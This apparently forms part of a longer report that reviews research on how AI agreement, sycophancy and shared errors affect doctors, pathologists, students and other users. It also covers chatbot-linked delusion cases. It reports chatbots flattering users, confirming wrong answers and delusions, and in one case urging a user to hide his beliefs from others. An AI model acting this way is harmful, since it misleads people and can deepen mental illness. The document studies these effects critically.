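A professional who disagrees with an AI also needs a way to check which of them is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of verifying answers may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at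 it, but she may have to redo most of the reasoning to check a diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Checking also takes time. The expert in the table would have to recheck 18% of her cases, which a busy clinic might not allow. None of these experiments varied the time available, so the effect of a busy schedule is an inference. In Qazi's trial, flawed advice made doctors less accurate even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case.

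These conditions could become harder to meet as professionals get used to AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The drop could have been caused by a loss of skill or by a change in the mix of patients. If the endoscopists did lose some skill, they also became less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

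Experience with the AI won't necessarily correct this. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Even an expert who makes her own judgment before seeing the AI's, then investigates and correctly resolves every disagreement, will miss 10 of the 100 AI errors in the example because she made the same mistakes herself.

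## What happens when an AI agrees with a professional's own mistake?

When a professional makes the same mistake as an AI, no disagreement alerts them to it. Disagreement often leads professionals to correct their mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians ranging from junior residents to professors made 1,300 assessments of ear images. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches led to the right diagnosis. Professors switched least often, but still did so about two-thirds of the time.

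### Doctors predicting ear infections

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen Business School, provides the most direct evidence on mistakes that a professional and an AI share. Eleven doctors from three Swedish hospitals read data on ten young children and predicted which ones would have repeated middle ear infections. Most of the doctors were consultants, and the group covered a range of specialties. They then saw an AI's prediction for each child and could change their own. Finally, they saw how much weight the AI gave to each of seven risk factors, such as earlier infections and breastfeeding, and could revise their predictions again. The AI was right about six children and wrong about four, but the doctors read that it met national guidelines.

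The 110 first predictions fall into four groups:

| Doctor's first prediction | AI's prediction | Do they clash? | Cases | Doctor wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 35 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 31 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | 24 | 23 |

When an AI agrees with a doctor's mistake, the doctor can't tell this false confirmation apart from agreement with a correct answer. One doctor remarked, "I don't change where I'm already correct." When the AI correctly contradicted the doctors, they fixed 18 of their 31 mistakes. When it shared their mistake, none of them changed their answer after seeing its prediction, and only one did after seeing its explanation.

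Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of the final errors (29 of 47, or 62%) to false confirmation. Six of those 29 began as correct predictions that doctors gave up after seeing the AI's. If we count only mistakes that the doctors had made by themselves, the share is 23 of 47, or 49%.

An AI's agreement could deprive the doctor of a correction that a better AI would have given her, or it could make her more attached to her mistake than if she had consulted nobody. The study provides evidence of the first harm but not the second, because it had no group that reconsidered the cases without an AI. A doctor in such a group would probably have kept her answer too, since she would have learned nothing new.

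The study is also a weak test of domain expertise. The doctors' first predictions were right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and they would have scored 70% by predicting repeated infections for every child. They couldn't examine anyone, and many worked in unrelated specialties. The AI was also wrong 40% of the time, so it shared more mistakes with the doctors than a more accurate AI would have.

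Rosenbacke found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, in data that Chanda and colleagues had collected from 109 clinicians diagnosing melanoma. The AI was correct about 80% of the time. False confirmation occurred in 6.7% of diagnoses by one of the thesis's counts and about 9% by another. Clinicians changed only 2.3% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI shared when they reported high trust in its advice on a case, compared with half when they reported low trust.

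In low-trust cases, clinicians also abandoned 40.5% of the correct diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, so they weren't necessarily good at spotting shared mistakes. These cases were harder, and clinicians may well have reported little trust in the AI because they had just gone against it. In their *Reply to* Rosenbacke's group, the melanoma researchers agreed that false confirmation matters and added that in 3.9% of cases, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with them. Teaching professionals to doubt every agreement would probably produce more of these errors.

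### How reassuring should agreement be?

Agreement from an independent source is good evidence. In the earlier example, an expert and an AI each got 900 of 1,000 two-choice questions right. How much she learns from its agreement depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes:

| Relationship between their errors | Times they agree | Times they agree and are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
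| She makes 40% of the AI's errors too | 880 | 40 (4.5%) |
| The AI always adopts her answer | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

Before consulting the AI, she had a 10% chance of being wrong. If an independent AI agrees with her, that chance falls to 1.2%, so she can reasonably feel much surer. If a perfectly sycophantic AI agrees with her, the chance stays at 10%, but she will feel just as sure if she thinks the AI is independent.

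The middle row is probably the most realistic for an AI that hasn't seen her answer. It is close to the rate at which doctors in the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also found that doctors and AI tend to struggle with the same patients. Across 158 hospital records of rare blood diseases, language models did better on the cases that the admitting doctors had diagnosed well (a correlation of 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the scoring method).

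Yu and colleagues then tested 28 physicians, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists, on five cases each. The physicians gave a diagnosis, then saw the ten diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model ranked most likely, and then its reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, while the specialists, who had started better, did not. When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help.

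The odds of failing to improve were about 46 times as high with such a list, but the margin of error ran from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is essentially unknown. Some effect was inevitable, because these lists didn't contain the correct diagnosis. The researchers didn't separate lists that included the physician's own wrong answer from lists that contradicted it. The experiment therefore shows that a faulty AI leaves professionals' errors in place, but not that its agreement strengthens them.

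When a professional and an AI make the same mistake, it may have started with the AI. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with an AI missed 35 diagnoses in 920 reviews, and the AI had made the same mistake in 19 of the 35. Those 19 came from six difficult cases. In four of these cases, pathologists found the cancer when they worked without the AI, which suggests that the AI had misled them. Researchers can tell whether an AI confirmed a professional's own mistake only if they record the professional's answer before she sees the AI's.

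### Can an AI give a second opinion?

In 2022 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a debate about whether an AI could replace the colleague a doctor asks for a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor can go ahead if the AI agrees with her but should ask another human if it differs substantially. Jongsma and Sand replied that a doctor and an AI can both be wrong, so agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. They wanted a second human opinion in either case.

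Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* that the effect of an AI agreeing with a professional's mistake depends on how common such false confirmation is. Their simulations suggest that it would be widespread in clinical practice. The abstract states that it would cut diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%", which is implausibly low. The thesis also describes the loss as up to 30 percentage points, which is more plausible.

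They recommend that doctors reach a decision before consulting the AI, receive reminders that it could be confirming a mistake, and examine its explanations critically. Deciding first reveals disagreements with the AI, but it doesn't help when the AI makes the same mistake. The doctors in the ear infection study decided first and saw explanations, yet they kept 23 of the 24 mistakes that the AI shared. Rosenbacke acknowledges that deciding first may have made them more reluctant to change their answers. A warning about the particular answer, like the traffic lights described earlier, seems more promising, provided it comes from a system that doesn't share the mistake.

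In the example with unrelated errors, Kempt and Nagel's rule would require a second human for only 180 of the 1,000 questions, while Jongsma and Sand's rule would require one for all 1,000. However, Kempt and Nagel's rule would miss 10 shared mistakes. It seems reasonable when an accurate AI judges the case independently and a mistake would do little harm. For a suspected heart attack, even a 1% chance of error may justify asking a second human.

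Some evidence also suggests that AI second opinions help on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

However, the rule of disagreement makes little sense if the doctor has already told a sycophantic chatbot what she thinks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns this problem. In one of its workflows, the AI lists its own diagnoses before comparing them with the clinician's. It labels each diagnosis as coming from the AI, the clinician or both, and criticises those that only the clinician proposed.

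*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments made separately is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

### Pathologists and matching estimates

Many professional judgments are estimates rather than yes-or-no answers, so an AI can err in the same direction as the professional and by nearly as much. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests require a minimum share of tumour cells, and an overestimate can lead to a false negative result. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen.

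The researchers focused on cases in which the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For every 10 points between the AI's estimate and an expert's first one, the final estimate ended up about 6 points from the AI's. By itself, this doesn't show a preference for agreement, because it would also happen if experts always moved 40% of the way towards the AI. The researchers therefore estimated how much weight the final answer gave to each source:

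| AI's estimate | Cases | Weight on expert's first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's, with a similar error | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The experts relied more on the AI and were more confident when it roughly shared their mistake. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence that fits their existing beliefs.

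This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. For the first row of the table, the researchers kept only cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. They didn't apply this condition to the second row, so part of the difference could come from how they selected the cases. The experts had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so they weren't necessarily defending an earlier answer. The researchers didn't test whether the difference in confidence was statistically significant. Experts may also have felt surer about clearer images, on which the AI was more likely to agree with them.

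Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make matters worse. They gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half the images, but the link between the AI's closeness to the first estimate and the expert's final agreement with it became slightly weaker (0.56, compared with 0.65 without the countdown). They didn't report a test of that difference. Reliance on the AI rose significantly under time pressure. They measured it as:

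reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

This measure is 0 if the expert keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias took over, so hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them. A busy professional may therefore be less likely to stick to her own mistake but more likely to adopt one the AI makes.

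Rosbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in which psychologists received AI recommendations about triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The psychologists were more willing to accept recommendations that matched their own judgment. Those who rated their expertise more highly were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

This scepticism helps a psychologist when she is right and the AI is wrong, but harms her when the reverse is true. Self-rated expertise is a poor guide to which case is more likely, as the research on doctors' self-assessment showed. A professional who accepted advice only when it agreed with her would never change a decision because of it, and would only become more confident in the decisions she had already made.

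### Would novices do any worse?

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that domain expertise protects users from sycophancy because experts notice when a chatbot is merely agreeing and correct it. Experts can even benefit from its deference, because it follows their good feedback and its answers improve. Novices give it bad feedback and so reinforce their own errors. This is plausible when the expert is right, but the paper doesn't explain how experts would notice when a chatbot agrees with their own mistake. It presents this protection as a mechanism rather than an experimental result.

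The closest experiment on novices is *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received a summary of the student's misconceptions, but only the first had instructions to validate those misconceptions.

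With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. Their wrong beliefs about the program weakened significantly only with the less sycophantic chatbot. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly, so the main effect was on how strongly students held their beliefs. Only seven of the 24 described a difference between the chatbots that related to agreement. Honest correction didn't always work, as one student rejected a correct diagnosis of the program's problem and then rated the chatbot as unreliable.

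One participant said that it's easy to spot wrong information "if you are well-versed in the field", but the study didn't test this. Bo and colleagues measured the students' knowledge of machine learning and adjusted for it, but they didn't check whether sycophancy did less harm to those who knew more. All the students were novices, so the range of knowledge was narrow anyway. (Students who used chatbots often were less affected, a result that bears on the next section.)

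Some studies have given experts and novices the same AI without deliberately making it agree with their mistakes. One of these, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), varied how far the AI personalised its advice. People with less investment expertise moved further towards the advice on every behavioural measure, even though those with more expertise trusted the AI's morals more.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* comes closer to testing this. Experts and non-experts looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. When the AI was wrong, examiners changed a wrong decision to a right one only five times in about 1,030 decisions. Non-experts made four of these corrections and experts made one, but non-experts made many more decisions. Five corrections are far too few to show which group was better at correcting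 a mistake that the AI shared.

No published experiment appears to have compared how experts and novices respond to the same AI sycophancy. To make that comparison, researchers could ask physicians and laypeople medical questions and record each person's answer and confidence. They would then randomly assign each answer to a chatbot that agrees with it, a chatbot that assesses it honestly, or no chatbot. They would need to do this for right answers as well as wrong ones, or participants might learn to take agreement as a sign that they were wrong.

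The main result would be the share of wrong answers that people kept:

harm from sycophancy = share kept after agreement − share kept after an honest reply

If this difference were smaller for physicians than for laypeople, expertise would protect physicians in the sense that matters for safeguards. Comparison with the group without a chatbot would show whether agreement entrenches a mistake or only fails to correct it.

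Such an experiment would be expensive because experts make few mistakes. Suppose people keep about 90% of their wrong answers when a chatbot agrees with them and 50% when it replies honestly. Researchers would then need roughly 530 wrong answers from each group for each of the two chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in harm between the groups. If physicians were wrong 10% of the time, they would have to answer more than 10,000 questions. If the questions were hard enough to make them wrong 40% of the time, they would have to answer about 2,700, or 20 each for about 130 physicians. The true number would be higher because answers from the same person tend to be alike, and because the group without a chatbot would also have to answer questions.

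The researchers could also end each case with contrary evidence, such as a positive blood test for a patient whom the physician had diagnosed with reflux. If the physician had become more attached to her diagnosis because the chatbot agreed with it, she would be slower to change it than a physician who had consulted nobody.

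## Does expertise, or knowledge of AI, help with beliefs outside one's field?

A physician can check a chatbot's answers about chest pain against her training, but that training helps much less when she asks about her pension, a boundary dispute or her own idea about quantum physics. It might still protect her by making her cautious about what she doesn't know. If she understands how chatbots work, that knowledge might also protect her, whatever the subject.

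### Claiming to know things that don't exist

A person has to notice where her knowledge ends to be cautious about what she doesn't know. Psychologists test this by asking people how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of them made up. Claiming to know the made-up terms is called *overclaiming*.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then showed them real financial terms mixed with fakes such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the fakes, regardless of how much they actually knew. The pattern persisted when the researchers warned participants that some terms were fictitious, so participants don't seem to have been showing off.

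Feeling like an expert seems to cause at least some overclaiming. MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015) summarises an experiment in which some participants took an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist. A chatbot that praises every question could have a similar effect, though no study appears to have tested this.

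Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that people who knew more about a subject overclaimed less, and that overclaiming was more common among those who merely thought they knew more. Real knowledge protected people most when they also rated their own knowledge highly. The British Psychological Society confused feeling like an expert with being one when it concluded from the 2015 study that experts "have a particular vulnerability" to overclaiming.

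This favours the physician when she is working in her own field. Outside it, the risk depends on whether she still feels like an expert. The 2015 study is somewhat reassuring because people who thought they knew a lot about a subject such as biology overclaimed specifically in that subject. A biologist's confidence therefore needn't spread to finance, though it seems more likely to spread to subjects she sees as extensions of her own, such as nutrition or psychology.

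### Experts in someone else's field

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions in a field where they lack expertise. A well-known example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Ballantyne argues that trespassers often lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both, and that without the skills they may not notice what they are missing. Experts who realise they are trespassing should therefore usually become less confident.

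Outsiders sometimes make important contributions to a field. In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez helped propose that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but the evidence for the impact is now very strong. However, Alvarez worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and their case rested on measurements of iridium in rock that other laboratories could repeat. We also tend to remember the outsiders who turned out to be right. Alvarez's success is a good reason to let outsiders propose theories, but it doesn't justify an outsider's trust in a theory that no specialist has examined.

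Chatbots make it easier for experts to trespass on other fields. In a few minutes, a physician can learn enough of the vocabulary of economics to discuss a theory of inflation and find papers that seem to support it. This could help her make a real contribution, but it could also make her feel that she is no longer an outsider. An economist would probably raise the standard objections at once, while a sycophantic chatbot might help her argue against them.

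Suppose she is right 90% of the time about medicine and 60% of the time about economics. She then has four times as many errors in economics for the chatbot to confirm. If she is 60% confident in a false economic opinion, it would take 11 net confirmations to make her 99% sure of it, by the simple rule in the simulated conversations described earlier. If she is 90% confident, as she usually is, it would take only six.

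Training doesn't seem to give people a general habit of impartiality that would make up for this. The judges who ignored politics in legal cases still divided along political lines when they rated the risks of nuclear power.

### Are people who understand AI harder to mislead?

*AI literacy*, or knowledge of how AI systems work and how to use them, could help a user discount a chatbot's flattery on any subject. However, a simulated user who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picked its replies was still sometimes misled.

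Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know more about AI tend to be less keen to use it. One of their studies compared 27 countries, and the other six tested individuals. In one of those six, 234 undergraduates answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI, then rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten additional correct answers. In another study, 401 online workers took a 17-question test. Those who scored higher had used AI tools less often in the previous six months.

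In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who know less about it and fills them with awe. The finding surprised many people. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

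The pattern reversed for some tasks. In the final experiment, people who knew more about AI were less willing to give it tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but more willing to give it other tasks. Knowledge may therefore make people more selective about using AI rather than generally hostile to it.

However, Tully and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, not how easily it misleads them. Someone who seldom uses a chatbot has fewer chances to be misled by one, but may be no less likely to believe its false claims when she does use it. It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI reduces people's enthusiasm for it, because the studies measured what participants already knew rather than teaching them about AI.

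### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later appeared as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*) suggests that technical knowledge of AI is associated with overconfidence. In the study, 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school entrance exam. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

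Participants who claimed a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only 0.21, so of two participants picked at random, the one who claimed more technical understanding would have the larger overestimate about 57% of the time. Two other parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical application, had no significant relation to overestimation.

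This could be another case of overclaiming, since participants rated their own AI literacy. Those who described themselves as technically knowledgeable expected higher scores but didn't get them. In the overclaiming research, people who thought highly of their knowledge also claimed more than they knew, and a proper test of knowledge gave a different result. An engineer who builds language models might judge her own performance accurately, but this study can't show whether she would.

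The evidence that AI itself makes people overconfident is also mixed. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues gave the same problems to 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and offered a bonus for accurate estimates:

| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so people with and without ChatGPT overestimated themselves about equally. The researchers didn't measure AI literacy in the group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI also overestimate themselves when they don't use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people slightly underestimated their scores on a six-question test, and the size of the error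 didn't differ significantly between those who had used AI and those who hadn't.

Robin Welsch, the senior researcher on the ChatGPT experiments, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and not much help in working with AI. This is plausible, because someone can know how a model predicts the next word without knowing how strongly the wording of a question affects the answer.

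### Training people to resist sycophancy

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried teaching this second kind of knowledge. They recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. Participants worked through four imaginary survival scenarios, two before the training and two after it. In each scenario, they ranked items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version.

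Everyone watched a video that introduced AI and warned that chatbots tend to agree with users. One group then learned five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

After the sycophancy training, the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a user's wrong item at exactly the same rank were about a quarter of the odds after the general tips. However, the training didn't reduce how often the wrong items appeared somewhere in GPT-4o's advice or make people's final rankings more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training may not be enough and that the systems themselves need to change.

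Even the one clear benefit is uncertain. Some of the improvement may have been a return to normal, because on a related measure, GPT-4o's ranking of the wrong items had matched the users' ranking more closely in the sycophancy group before the training. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. Because both groups saw the warning about sycophancy, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped.

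The same experiment gives some evidence that domain expertise helps. People who began with better rankings received better advice and ended with better rankings. Each extra wrong item in a user's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. Some of this link may exist because the same items were hard for both the user and the model. Still, someone who knows the subject may get more from a chatbot than someone who knows only how to question it.

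The three main studies seem to disagree about AI literacy partly because they measured different things:

| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tests | People who knew more were usually less keen to use AI |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Participants' ratings of themselves | People who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated their scores slightly more |
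| Koyuturk and colleagues | Training in countering sycophancy | The chatbot copied mistakes less exactly, but people were no more accurate |

All three results could be true of the same person. She might do well on a test of AI, use chatbots sparingly and write careful prompts, yet still be too sure of the answers she gets. None of the studies tested whether people who know more about AI more often drop a false belief after a chatbot has agreed with it.

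Practice may help more than technical knowledge. In the experiment on repairing faulty programs, students who frequently used chatbots were less affected by sycophancy. But the experiment had only 24 students, and frequent users may have differed in other ways. A course on AI didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan, who still followed some of the errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

### A medical professional who understood language models

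Pierre and colleagues describe one of the most detailed cases of a delusion involving a chatbot, that of a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She had worked with large language models during her education and in her job, and had a firm understanding of how they work, but she had never used a chatbot.

Ms. A had no history of psychosis or mania, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She first used GPT-4o after being on call, when she had a 36-hour sleep deficit. She began with a variety of tasks, some of them mundane, but she also wanted to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

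She stayed up another night talking to the chatbot. She gave it more details about her brother, pressed it to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had supposedly left online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy."

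A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and long conversations about a possible relationship. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept too little while travelling by air and again came to believe that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic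 and went home after three days without persistent delusions.

Her technical knowledge didn't protect her. It may even have made the belief more plausible to her, since a language model can imitate a dead person's writing and her brother had the skills to set one up, though this is speculation. Her remark about GPT-5 suggests that she knew she could steer the chatbot, which would have given her a good reason not to treat its answers as independent evidence.

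The chatbot's contribution is much harder to determine. Ms. A had several other risk factors, including her mood disorder, lack of sleep, stimulant use and what she described as a longstanding tendency towards magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues report that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests she might have become ill anyway. But they think the transcript shows that the chatbot helped form the first set and didn't merely feature in them.

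She had recovered from the same false belief before her second episode. That experience should have helped her more than any course on AI, but the belief returned when she was short of sleep and off her antipsychotic. An illness that damages judgment can leave people unable to use what they know, as happens in anosognosia.

### What individual cases can't show

A Danish man in his twenties had fewer of these risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, didn't use drugs, and generally slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. He used ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis, then uploaded about 200 pages of his diary for a psychological assessment, which made him feel that ChatGPT knew him.

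Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who wouldn't understand. After he contacted several leading politicians, his family took him to hospital, where doctors diagnosed mania. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

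He is certain that he wouldn't have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but he was also under severe stress. A close relative was dying, and both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, sometimes without warning. He also kept using ChatGPT in hospital, where it continued to confirm his delusions while his symptoms gradually improved. The case shows that a capable student can become deluded while using a chatbot, but he had no known expertise in AI or psychiatry that might have protected him.

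In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, describes three ways heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be connected. The chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone who wouldn't otherwise have had it, or it could make an existing tendency worse. Heavy use could also be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who showers a lot when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

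So many people use chatbots that some will, by coincidence, become psychotic while using them. If 1 person in 4,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, a billion users would have 250,000 such episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would be doctors or software engineers, and their transcripts might well contain a chatbot agreeing with their delusions.

Individual cases also can't show whether skilled users are safer. Ms. A's case shows that knowing about language models isn't always enough to prevent delusions, but people whose knowledge did protect them wouldn't be hospitalized for delusions. To find out whether such knowledge helps, researchers would have to compare the rate of delusions among users with and without it.

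Larger collections of cases haven't filled this gap. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers more than 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, but gives the age and gender of only four of them and doesn't report anyone's occupation or education. The researchers also looked for people who believed that chatbots had harmed them and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they couldn't estimate how common such experiences are.

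*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of health records at a large medical centre found that 61% of its cases of "AI psychosis" were in patients having their first episode. People who have never been psychotic may be less able to recognise what is happening to them, but they may also be younger and use chatbots more. The 61% would suggest that they are especially vulnerable only if first-episode patients made up less than 61% of all patients with psychosis who used chatbots. The figure describes patients' psychiatric history, so it can't show whether their education or profession made any difference.

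### Scientific theories and computer-checked proofs

In the chat logs, nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories with a chatbot. One became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot compared them to geniuses. Another came to believe, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Across all the logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or their ideas.

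When a chatbot praises nearly every theory, its praise is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the theories that amateurs bring to a chatbot is correct, and the chatbot calls 95% of the correct theories and 90% of the wrong ones groundbreaking. An amateur who is told her theory is groundbreaking should raise her estimate of the probability that it's correct from 0.10% to 0.11%. An expert's theories are much more likely to be correct to begin with, but the praise would be equally weak evidence for them.

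Trained scientists also disagree about work done with AI. In 2025 the theoretical physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* about whether quantum mechanics could be modified without conflicting with relativity. Hsu said the main idea had come from GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, objected that the paper's central mathematical test didn't establish what it was supposed to. The paper had passed peer review, and this was a scientific dispute, not a delusional spiral. But most people outside the field can't judge who is right, and a chatbot's assessment of the paper wouldn't settle the matter.

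Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem by using a proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The author's credentials and confidence make no difference. AI systems now write original proofs in this form, so a mathematician can rely on a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. If the amateur's new branch of mathematics contained a precise theorem, a proof checker could test a proof of it.

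But the checker confirms only the statement it is given. If an AI translates a user's idea into Lean, it might prove something weaker than she intended or add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial. A checker also cannot show that a set of equations describes the physical world. In Hsu's case, it could have confirmed the algebra without resolving Oppenheim's objection, which was about whether the test answered the physical question.

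A user from outside mathematics would therefore still need a specialist, but the specialist would have much less to do. The computer could check the proof, leaving the specialist to check whether the definitions, assumptions and theorem match what the user believes she has discovered.

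## Should expert users get fewer safeguards?

AI companies must decide whether a chatbot should apply fewer safeguards when a user says she is a doctor. Other systems differ on whether expertise matters. A proof checker, for example, applies the same rules to professors and amateurs, while legal standards are often higher for people with training.

### How the law treats trained users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, so a company may need clearance before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that help health professionals make decisions. The agency published its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026, according to an FDA presentation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that programs making recommendations to patients or carers don't qualify, although the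 agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. Two programs that give identical advice could therefore face different rules if one is meant for doctors and the other for patients.

A program for professionals has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
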